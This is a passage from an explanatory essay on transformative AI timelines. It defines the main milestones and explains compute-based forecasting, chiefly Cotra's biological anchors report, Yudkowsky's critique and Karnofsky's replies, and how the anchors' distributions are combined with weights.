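# Forecasting when transformative AI will arrive: anchors, weighted mixtures and statements of probability

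## What does a forecast of transformative AI predict?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. It does not exist yet, and people who study the question disagree about whether it is a few years or many decades away. Some estimate how much computing power building it would take and when somebody could afford that much. Others give a probability based on everything they know, or write only that it is "plausible" by a certain year. Comparing the years that two forecasters name is not enough to tell whether they agree, because they may have different events in mind or mean different things by naming a year.

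Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. His rough definition is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which an AI system can meet in any one of these ways:

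- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that goes on to be the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

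The rough definition describes AI's effect on the world, while the detailed definition's item on jobs describes what AI can do, so an AI system could meet the detailed definition some time before the economy changed much. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other, but thought anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complained that most people who encountered the definition took it to mean a much smaller change than intended, along the lines of the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, either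 world war, or the second and third industrial revolutions.

### Other milestones

Many well-known forecasts are about something other than transformative AI. Large surveys of AI researchers have asked about *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning machines that outperform people at every task, and about the *full automation of labour*, which concerns occupations rather than tasks. The definition of high-level machine intelligence has also varied. When Karnofsky wrote in 2016, it meant AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a much weaker requirement. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use both definitions in different chapters of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. Their review is about *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, which they define as AI that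 does most economically valuable work at or above human level.

The *Automated Coder* is a far narrower milestone from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The engineers might still be useful at that point, and nothing outside the company needs to have changed.

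| Milestone | What has to be true | Even odds by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated Coder | An AI company would sooner lose its engineers than its coding AI | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, early 2026) |
| High-level machine intelligence | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 (2023 survey, as reported by Sarma and colleagues) |
| Full automation of labour | Machines can take over every occupation | 2116 (same survey) |

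The survey rows come from the same group of researchers in the same year, and they are 69 years apart.

Transformative AI has no fixed place in this list. Karnofsky meant it to be less demanding than high-level machine intelligence, because AI could transform the world through a few fields while remaining poor at others. An AI that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technological progress enormously and still be unable to do most jobs. But machines able to do every job might also exist for years before they have an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

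For this reason Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is widely deployed and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. These stages can be far apart. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. AI may well spread faster, since software doesn't require rewiring factories, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

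Forecasts also depend on assumptions that forecasters don't always state. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project clarified that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Until then its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, while some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming there would be none.

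### Measuring computation

Several of the most detailed forecasts are based on computing power. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a visual guide to one of them, explains that if computation is a key bottleneck to AI progress, forecasters can replace the much vaguer question of when transformative AI will arrive with one about a measurable quantity.

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP that go into it. According to Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which is a 3 followed by 23 zeros. A machine that performs 10^15 operations a second would need nearly ten years to do that much arithmetic, and a hundred such machines would need about five weeks. (FLOP is a total. Writers also use "FLOPS" or "FLOP/s" for operations per second,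 which is a speed.)

Numbers like these are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 67 times as much as GPT-3, or a little under two orders of magnitude more. In this field, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three is fairly good, and some quantities in later sections are uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

Raw FLOP leave something out, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *Effective compute* corrects for this:

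effective compute = training FLOP × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, using algorithms that need only a tenth of the computation that the base year's algorithms needed for the same result. The run's effective compute is then 10^26 FLOP, the amount a developer would have needed to build an equally capable model with the base year's algorithms.

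The weak point is the phrase "equally capable". The AI Futures Project notes that measuring how much more efficient algorithms have become requires first choosing a measure of capability, and different measures can give different answers. The group also increasingly doubts that a single figure for training compute determines what a model can do. Its model still uses effective compute, but since mid-2026 its website has by default shown a capability index that combines many benchmarks.

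### Probabilities over years

A forecast of an uncertain date is naturally expressed as a probability distribution, which assigns a share of the probability to each year and, if the forecaster thinks it possible, a share to "never". In an invented example, a forecaster in 2025 gives a 10% chance that some milestone will arrive in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. The most likely single year, called the *mode*, is 2027, but the chance that the milestone has arrived by the end of that year is only 30%. Adding up the shares like this gives the *cumulative* distribution, which is the probability of arrival by each date. The *median* is 2029, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. The forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely to come before that year as after it.

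Forecasters usually publish cumulative probabilities. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* summarised the results of a 2020 report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra as a better than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Subtracting each figure from the next gives the probability that it arrives in the period between them. Roughly 40 percentage points fall in the 19 years from 2036 to 2055, or about two a year, and about 30 fall in the 45 years from 2055 to 2100, or about two thirds of a point a year. The remaining 20% or so covers arrival after 2100 and the possibility that transformative AI never arrives.

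People often confuse a forecast's mode with its median. The best-known case is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superhuman during 2027. Many readers took the title as the date by which the authors expected this to happen. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. One of them, Eli Lifland, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but nearly everyone on the team still regarded 2027 as the most likely year or close to it.

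Comparing a mode with a median can distort accounts of how forecasts change. Sarma and colleagues say Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. If the later figure is a median, as seems likely, part of that change comes from comparing it with an earlier mode.

The two differ because these distributions are lopsided. A milestone can't arrive before today, but it could arrive many decades from now. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. So he put 40 points of probability into five years, and the next 40 into more than fifty. Someone who heard only "2032" wouldn't know that he saw a 10% chance of it arriving in less than two years, and the same chance that it wouldn't arrive by 2085.

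### Where the numbers come from

Cotra's report uses a **model built from parts**. It estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI system comparable to a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when someone will be able to afford that much. The model calculates the date from separate estimates of each ingredient, such as the size of the system or the falling price of computation.

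A forecaster can also give **a number by judgement**. In 2016 Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He found surveys and trends in computing power of little help, and relied more on long discussions of recent progress with a few technical advisers. He said the view rested on "a large number of undocumented conversations" and did not expect to convince anyone with it. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would yield a probability of 10% or more, and highly confident that it would yield 1% or more.

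Some forecasts are **statements in words**. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that they are highly uncertain about timing but find it "plausible" that powerful AI systems will be developed by 2030. They give no probability, so a reader could take "plausible" to mean 10% or 60%. Because the time may be short, they concentrate on safety measures that developers can quickly add to the way they already train AI.

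In practice, forecasters mix these methods. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the values in its model rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Its members then use their judgement to adjust the model's results and reach what they call an all-things-considered forecast. In mid-2026 the model, using Brendan Halstead's estimates, gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. He thought that was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Building a model still requires judgement, but it breaks one large judgement into smaller ones, some of which other people can check against evidence.

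### Why people want a forecast

Forecasts matter in practice because preparation takes time. Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance need years of legislative and administrative work, so a government that waits for mass layoffs will act too late. Tests for dangerous capabilities have to be ready before a company releases the model. Some policies, such as keeping technical expertise inside government, are worth having on any timeline. But strict safety rules in the near term make sense only if powerful AI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to the workforce makes sense only if it isn't.

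Sarma and colleagues take seriously the argument that governments should plan for the early dates because being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too soon. But they think the same reasoning can justify almost any precaution if the possible catastrophe is big enough. Premature rules also do harm that is harder to see, because they impose compliance burdens that favour large companies and deter people from starting research.

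Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals and predictions of a specific year as weak ones, because the latter have no track record and shift a great deal with their assumptions. This is sensible, but planners still need the probabilities. A ten-year programme is a good investment only if there is a fair chance that transformative AI is at least ten years away, and Sarma and colleagues accept that on the shortest credible timelines many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time.

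## How do biological anchors yield an estimate of the computing power needed?

Nobody has trained a transformative AI system, so nobody can measure how much computation it takes. Forecasters have often based their estimates on the human brain, since it is the only known example of human-level intelligence. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the most thorough attempt.

Cotra estimates how many FLOP it would take to train a single *model* (one trained AI system, such as GPT-3) that would transform the world if people ran many copies of it. She assumes that its developers have only the methods of 2020 and a few years to work on them. She told Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast that a model counts as transformative if it would make the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

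No quantity in biology obviously corresponds to training a model. A child learns for a couple of decades, but starts with a brain that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Cotra worked out six hypotheses, each with a different biological anchor, and gave each one a probability distribution over training FLOP. These are the medians:

| Hypothesis | What training resembles | Median FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
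| Lifetime | One person growing up, with an allowance for less efficient learning | 10^28 |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized model that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 |
| Genome | Training a model with brain-like speed but only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Training a brain-sized model that gets feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 |
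| Neural network, long horizon | Training a brain-sized model that gets feedback after months or years | 10^38 |
| Evolution | Repeating the evolution of nervous systems | 10^41 |

Even the lowest of these medians is about 30,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-3, and the highest is 13 orders of magnitude above the lowest.

### The brain's computing power

Cotra told Filan that the most important number to get right is how much computation the brain does, because it affects every anchor directly or indirectly. She took the number from a report by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith.

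Carlsmith's central estimate comes from counting signals at synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and each carries a signal about once a second. If each signal takes one to ten FLOP, the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. Neurons may also do complicated processing internally, but the brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so this processing would dominate the total only if each neuron used more than a thousand times as many FLOP as each synapse.

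Carlsmith consulted experts and examined many ways the brain might do a lot more computation than estimated, and found most of them implausible. This responds to the usual objection, that the brain is mysterious and so must do much more computation than we have counted. Still, no measurement can settle how many arithmetic operations a firing synapse is worth. The *Planned summary for the Alignment Newsletter*, which covers Cotra's whole report, gives her range for the brain as 10^13 to 10^16 FLOP per second, with a long tail of higher values.

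### One lifetime

The lifetime anchor starts from how much computation a brain does while a person grows up. Cotra allows a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for an infant to reach peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

That is only about ten times the computing power DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft and cost around $1 million to train. If developers could make a model learn as efficiently as a child, transformative AI would have been affordable in 2020.

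Cotra doubts that a transformative model could be trained with only as much computation as a human brain performs on the way to adulthood, so she multiplies the median estimate of that amount by a thousand to get 10^27 FLOP. AI models learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar played StarCraft for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes, yet neither came close to being transformative. Babies may also be born with abilities that a model would have to learn, such as an intuitive grasp of faces or physical objects. And a rough comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano found that manufactured things tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts. Cotra admits that her factor is somewhat arbitrary, and she puts a very wide distribution around it, with a long tail of higher values.

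Her last adjustment is based on AI training so far rather than on biology. If 10^23 FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar, were enough, some company would probably have trained a transformative model already. So she rules out values below 10^23, discounts those between 10^23 and 10^27 by less as they increase, and leaves those above 10^27 unchanged. She applies this to all six hypotheses, but it matters most for the lifetime anchor, which loses about 30% of its probability. The median of what remains is about 10^28 FLOP, 10,000 times the raw count.

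### The whole of evolution

A child learns quickly because natural selection shaped the brain to do so. If researchers can't find a shortcut to that ability, they may have to search for it much as evolution did. The evolution anchor is an estimate of how much computation evolution's search involved.

Cotra multiplies the typical total rate of computation in our ancestors' nervous systems by the time since neurons first appeared. She takes the typical ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm with several thousand synapses, and therefore credits it with 10^4 FLOP per second. She assumes that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time, so together they performed about 10^25 FLOP per second. Over roughly 10^16 seconds, this comes to 10^41 FLOP.

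The estimate ignores larger brains because tiny animals have probably always been abundant, while people did not exist for most of evolutionary history. Today, though, the world's seven billion people together perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, nearly as much as all the nematodes.

The inputs are very rough. Elsewhere Cotra puts the ancestors' total at 3 × 10^24 FLOP per second, and she describes the period as 600 million years in one place and about a billion in another. A billion years is 3 × 10^16 seconds, and with these figures the answer hardly changes:

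3 × 10^24 FLOP per second × 3 × 10^16 seconds = 9 × 10^40 FLOP, or about 10^41

Cotra thinks developers could very probably manage with less computation than evolution used. AlphaStar's entire training run took about as much computation as evolution performed in three hundredths of a second. If machine learning were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should be only about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish. Evolution also wasted a lot of computation, because populations were much larger than an efficient search would need and an animal's survival depended heavily on luck. Cotra nevertheless left the median at 10^41, partly because her count omits some things, such as whatever came before true neurons. She included a long tail of lower values to allow for the possibility that less computation is needed.

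*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects other omissions her critics have found and the size of the correction each would require. For instance, anyone repeating evolution on a computer would also have to simulate an environment for the animals. One critic estimates that this would take a negligible amount of computation next to 10^41 FLOP, while another, who imagined simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule, estimates 10^60 FLOP. There is also a selection effect. We could only find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so Earth may have been unusually lucky, and a typical attempt might take up to a million times as much computation.

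Ahuja and Schmidt also calculated an upper limit from the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun. They converted that energy to FLOP at the rate the human body achieves and got about 2 × 10^40, which is encouragingly close to Cotra's figure. But this only limits how much computation evolution could have done, which they point out is different from how much developers would need to do.

### A brain-sized neural network

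Cotra relies most on the three neural network anchors. These take only the brain's speed from biology, and get the rest from the way researchers were training AI models in 2020. The formula is

Train FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

- **F** is how much computation the model does per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second.
- **H** is the effective horizon length, or how much experience the model needs, in subjective seconds, before it can tell whether a change to it helped.
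- **P** is the number of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
- **K** and **α** are constants that convert the number of parameters into the number of data points the model has to learn from, K·P^α. Each data point is one horizon's worth of experience.

**F is about 10^16 FLOP.** For a language model, a subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words, which is how many a person reads in a second. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that does a thousand times as many operations per second as the brain but also reads a thousand times faster, so it does the same amount of computation per subjective second as a person.

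Cotra reached 10^16 by adding one order of magnitude to the brain's 10^15. As she told Filan, a transformative model doesn't need all of a human's abilities, which might save a factor of ten, but human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than nature's. An eye, for example, has far more "megapixels" than a camera, is smaller and takes fewer resources to make. She also widened her uncertainty range considerably.

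**P, the number of parameters, is about 3 × 10^14.** In an ordinary neural network, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP per input. Cotra expects a transformative model to process 0.1 to 10 inputs per subjective second, which fits how often synapses fire, how fast people talk and how quickly they react. Each parameter would therefore account for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per subjective second. She chose about 30, towards the upper end on a logarithmic scale, because developers have a reason to keep the number of parameters down. Dividing the model's 10^16 FLOP per subjective second by 30 gives P, which is roughly the number of synapses in the brain.

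**K is 1,700 and α is 0.8.** These come from Part 2 of Cotra's report. The exponent α determines how quickly the need for data grows as models get larger. According to the *Planned summary for the Alignment Newsletter*, theoretical results pointed to an α of 1, meaning that data grows in proportion to parameters. One study of language models gave 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure, and a study of a wider range of tasks gave 1.39. Cotra thought the language-model study more relevant and settled on 0.8, with a lot of uncertainty. If a model has a thousand times as many parameters as another, an α of 0.8 means that it needs about 250 times as much data, and an α of 1 means that it needs a thousand times as much. (A careful later measurement for language models, known as Chinchilla, gave 1.)

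With these values, the number of data points is

1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14

or about two for every parameter. Multiplying by F gives 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP for each subjective second of H. Cotra divides the possible values of H into three ranges, each covering three orders of magnitude:

| Horizon | Range of H | Middle of the range | Formula with central values | Cotra's median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
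| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 |

The last two columns differ by a factor of 2 to 20, probably because Cotra ran entire probability distributions through the formula, and the median of the output needn't equal the result of using only the medians. Summaries of her report also differ slightly. Epoch AI puts the short-horizon median at 10^32 and the long-horizon median at 10^37. These differences are small compared with the effect of H, which can change the answer by nine orders of magnitude.

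### Effective horizon length

In her interview with Filan, Cotra explained the idea with examples of what counts as a single data point. A language model predicts the next word and gets feedback at once. A system learning StarCraft might play for ten minutes before it wins or loses. Someone might work on a hard maths problem for an hour before checking the answer. In evolution, an animal lives for years before it is clear whether it has reproduced. The formula counts each of these as one data point, so if feedback takes a year instead of a second, training takes about 30 million times as much computing power.

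A smaller example in Cotra's report shows how this works. Suppose somebody wants a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Learning a game takes about an hour, so H is 3,600 seconds. Cotra guesses that the model would have to be larger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, and uses 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10^9 parameters. The formula then gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost around $200 million in 2020. Cotra wasn't surprised that nobody had paid that much for such a model.

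Cotra thinks a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do in order to take over many different jobs or do original science. *Gradient descent*, the standard way to train neural networks by making many small corrections, is much less efficient than human learning, and she didn't expect anyone to fix this soon. Developers could instead use gradient descent to train a model that learns in its own, more efficient way, an approach called *meta-learning*. Evolution did something like this for animals, and it got feedback about once a generation. Cotra therefore treats a horizon of months or years as the natural starting assumption.

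She also gives many reasons why it could be much shorter:

- People can reward a model for steps that are likely to pay off later, much as parents praise children for brushing their teeth.
- Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and have it chain them together.
- A skill that a model learns on short tasks may carry over to long ones. A model that has really learned the rules of addition can add numbers of any length.
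- Long-term skills may be simple enough to learn from few examples. OpenAI's system for the game Dota played matches of about 20 minutes but needed a horizon of only about two, since its very strong fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

Most real tasks combine skills with different horizons, and the effective horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's simple models, a fixed share of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of what is left goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80%, and 4.4 years if it is 20%. She had no good way to choose between such shares, and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

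Experiments could help in principle, but they are hard to do well. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* points out that even world-class teams have probably published wrong values for how data requirements grow with model size, and its author is therefore sceptical about using horizon lengths in forecasts. H is the least certain number in the formula and has the largest effect, so the three neural network medians are better read as estimates that depend on an assumed H than as measurements.

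### The genome

The human genome contains about 750 megabytes of information, which is tiny compared with the number of synapses in the brain. Evolution searched through compact genomes that contain instructions for growing a brain, rather than through every possible arrangement of synapses. The genome anchor applies if AI developers can do something similar.

Cotra uses the same formula and the same F, but sets P at 7.5 × 10^8, one parameter for each byte. Because the model would be learning what evolution learned, she assumes a horizon of 1 to 32 years. The smaller P reduces the data so much that the median, about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, is lower than the median for a neural network with a medium horizon.

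She doubts that anyone could design such a model quickly. Ordinary neural networks do between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and this one would do millions. Mice also provide some evidence against the idea, because their genomes are about the same size as ours. If genome size were what mattered, training a model to learn video games would have cost little more than $2 million in 2020. Researchers had tried and failed to produce that sort of learning, which is easier to explain if the price was closer to $200 million.

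Cotra finds another reading of the anchor more plausible. A developer could train an ordinary, very large network, and the genome would give a rough idea of how many of its data points need a long horizon. On this reading, the anchor is a guess about the mix of skills with different horizons.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has been writing about advanced AI since the 1990s, thinks the whole approach is a mistake. He argues this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a largely imaginary conversation with earlier forecasters and Open Philanthropy.

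The brain uses about 20 watts of power, but this doesn't tell us when human-level AI will arrive, because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky argues that we also have no reason to expect the first human-level AI to need about as much computation as the brain, because we don't know how the brain turns its operations into intelligence or how that AI will.

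In his view, the computing power that AI requires depends on how much people know about building it. To predict a date, a forecaster would need to know how fast that knowledge will grow and how much computing power AI would require at each stage of that growth. Nobody can plot either. Biology provides only one data point, how much computation intelligence took when evolution produced it without foresight.

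Yudkowsky also thinks the errors are predictable. An estimate that assumes today's best method will usually be too high, because researchers are always looking for methods that need less computation and seldom forget the ones they have. Cotra allows for better algorithms by assuming that the computation needed halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky replies that this treats progress as doing the same thing with less computation. By his arithmetic, it implies that someone with only the techniques of 2006 could have matched any AI system of 2021 by using about fifty times as much computing power, which he finds absurd.

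The blogger nostalgebraist found a related oddity in the neural network anchors. Some improvements in efficiency make Cotra's forecast later, because she fixes the size of the model by how much computation it takes to run. For example, researchers learned after 2020 that training smaller models on more data gives better results for the same computation. That ought to bring transformative AI closer. But Cotra's formula requires a brain-sized model, however good smaller ones become, and training it now requires more data than before.

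Yudkowsky also argues that Cotra is the latest in a line of forecasters who each believed they had corrected the previous one's mistake. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec studied the retina and estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that human-level AI would follow. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10^16 operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. Around 2006 someone estimated the computation in evolution at around 10^43 and concluded that AI was a long way off. Yudkowsky adds that the 2050 median in Cotra's 2020 report fits "Platt's Law", a half-serious rule that forecasts always put AI thirty years away.

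### Karnofsky's replies

Karnofsky, whose organisation had commissioned the report, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Platt's Law fitted the record of past forecasts only loosely. His own median was 40 years away, and several people he knew who had studied Cotra's report estimated 15 years or less, so using the method did not commit anyone to 30 years. He is right, because a coincidence with a rule of thumb is weak evidence against a calculation, especially one whose users reach such different answers.

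Karnofsky also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020. His own median when he wrote this was about 2060, and he thought Moravec's forecast looked impressive next to the common view that AI was nowhere in sight. That may be fair to the date, but it is weaker support for the method. Moravec was almost exactly right about the hardware, so his forecast was a good test of whether a computer as fast as the brain is enough, and it turned out not to be.

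Cotra thinks early forecasters worked out the computation needed to run a brain but underestimated the computation needed to find the right program to run. She uses her anchors mostly to estimate this second amount. This is a real improvement, and the comparison with 20 watts damages her estimate less than Moravec's because her neural network formula draws on how AI models actually learn. Epoch AI also notes that larger training runs have brought regular and predictable improvements, and that many successful techniques were decades old before computers became powerful enough for them to work well. This is evidence that more computation helps, but it doesn't show how much is needed to reach human abilities, and for that Cotra still depends on the comparison with biology.

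Karnofsky's main reply is that Yudkowsky misread what the anchors are for. Cotra argues that once developers can afford to build transformative AI by training one enormous model, somebody will probably have done so or found a cheaper way. She never claimed that developers would actually use that method. Her estimate was always a soft upper limit, so the discovery of better methods doesn't refute it.

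In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of Cotra's method. He thinks developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI the way Cotra describes, and that computing power probably isn't the only major obstacle. But on Cotra's projections, by 2060 they could afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing, and they would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. By 2100 they could afford to repeat all the computation in evolution. Karnofsky therefore puts the probability of transformative AI at about 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. He can sympathise with estimates between 25% and 75% for 2060, but would struggle to understand one outside that range.

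This is a good answer to the complaint that AI won't be built like a brain. But it still assumes that the compute-intensive method would work if nothing more efficient did, and Yudkowsky doubted that. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Later models improved well past that point, although developers also changed how they trained them. Karnofsky called his own assumption, that something not too different from GPT would be enough, "tentative and probably true".

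An upper limit also doesn't show how far below it the true figure lies. Yudkowsky's objection holds here, because if methods that need less computing power are likely to turn up, the middle of Cotra's distribution is too high. Cotra recognised the problem. She thought her model probably overestimated the probability for the next few years, when regulation or a shortage of data might hold developers back, and underestimated it for the distant future, when they might have found an entirely different method. She judged that these errors roughly cancelled out and kept her median as a central estimate, while admitting that she was weighing many considerations in her head. Effective compute has since grown faster than she projected, as Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) recounts, but that was an error in her trends rather than in the anchors.

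The anchors are least useful for deciding how soon transformative AI could arrive. Cotra's strongest evidence against very small training runs is that companies had already tried them without transforming the world, which has nothing to do with brains. Karnofsky accepts that the anchors needn't change the mind of someone who has other reasons to expect transformative AI soon. He argued against early dates because he hadn't seen a strong argument for them and thought the burden of proof lay with whoever predicts something so extraordinary.

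## How are several anchors combined into one distribution?

To forecast a date, Cotra had to combine the distributions from her six hypotheses into one. She used a *weighted mixture*, an average in which each distribution counts according to the probability that it is the right one:

p(x) = Σ wᵢpᵢ(x)

Here x is the base-10 exponent of the training requirement, so x = 34 means 10^34 FLOP. pᵢ(x) is the probability density at x if hypothesis i is right, and wᵢ is the weight of that hypothesis. Σ means summing the products wᵢpᵢ(x) over all the hypotheses, and the weights sum to 1.

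A mixture averages probabilities, not amounts of computation. Averaging the six medians with Cotra's weights would give about 10^40 FLOP, because the evolution anchor's median of 10^41 FLOP is so large that the others barely affect the result. In the mixture, the evolution anchor's 10% weight means it contributes 10% of the total probability, however large its median is.

### What a weight means

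The 10% weight on the evolution anchor is the probability that the smallest training run sufficient for transformative AI would need as much computation as evolution used. Cotra thinks there is a much higher chance, 90%, that this much computation or less would be enough.

She also interprets the hypotheses broadly. If a successful training run needed an amount of computation well within one hypothesis's range, she would count that hypothesis as right, even if the developers had built the model in a way she never imagined. The weights therefore mainly reflect her view of how much computation is necessary, and only loosely her view of how developers would use it.

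### The weights and the reasons for them

| Hypothesis | Median FLOP | Weight | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 35% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 65% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% | 100% |

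Cotra started with the bottom row. Models could already recognise objects and control movement, abilities that natural selection strongly favoured, after far less computation than evolution needed to produce them. The evolution anchor's median is 18 orders of magnitude above AlphaStar's training run. She doubted that even experts could be confident that a run of that size would fail, since most of them never consider the possibility. She therefore assigned only a 10% probability to needing more computation. She thought 25% would be defensible, but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%.

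Next she put 80% on training needing no more compute than the long-horizon neural network anchor. She treated this anchor as a "naive default" because it assumes a roughly brain-sized model, ordinary training methods and no shortcut to long-term skills. It could still be too low if gradient descent got stuck before finding a model that worked, or if the model had to be many orders of magnitude larger than the brain. She saw no strong reason to expect either. She could understand someone who said a third instead of 80%, but not much less.

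She then divided up the 80%:

- **Lifetime, 5%.** Developers would need either a model much smaller than the brain that could learn from very short tasks, or a large one that learned about as efficiently as a baby, which existing models don't.
- **Short horizon, 20%.** Several researchers told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the cost of training. Skills learned that way might then carry over to longer tasks.
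- **Genome, 10%.** She gave it this much mainly because the genome might indicate how much of an ordinary network's training data needs a long horizon.
- **Medium horizon, 30%.** This was her favourite. If the natural horizon is several months, shortcuts such as rewarding promising early steps could plausibly reduce it by two or three orders of magnitude, to hours or days. Getting down to seconds or minutes would take a reduction of five or six.

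These weights add up to 65%, which leaves 15% for the long horizon to bring the total to 80%. The evolution anchor gets the next 10%, so both weights are remainders. The long horizon, the "default" hypothesis, ends up with half the weight of the medium horizon because Cotra expected some of the shortcuts to work.

Epoch AI's guide lists weights of 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one. This looks like a mistake, because Cotra gives a total of 35% for the three hypotheses that need the least compute, which requires 20% on the short horizon. The discrepancy makes little difference to the middle of the mixture.

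She says that these weights depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. A later section asks whether anyone can check them.

### The cut for training runs already within reach

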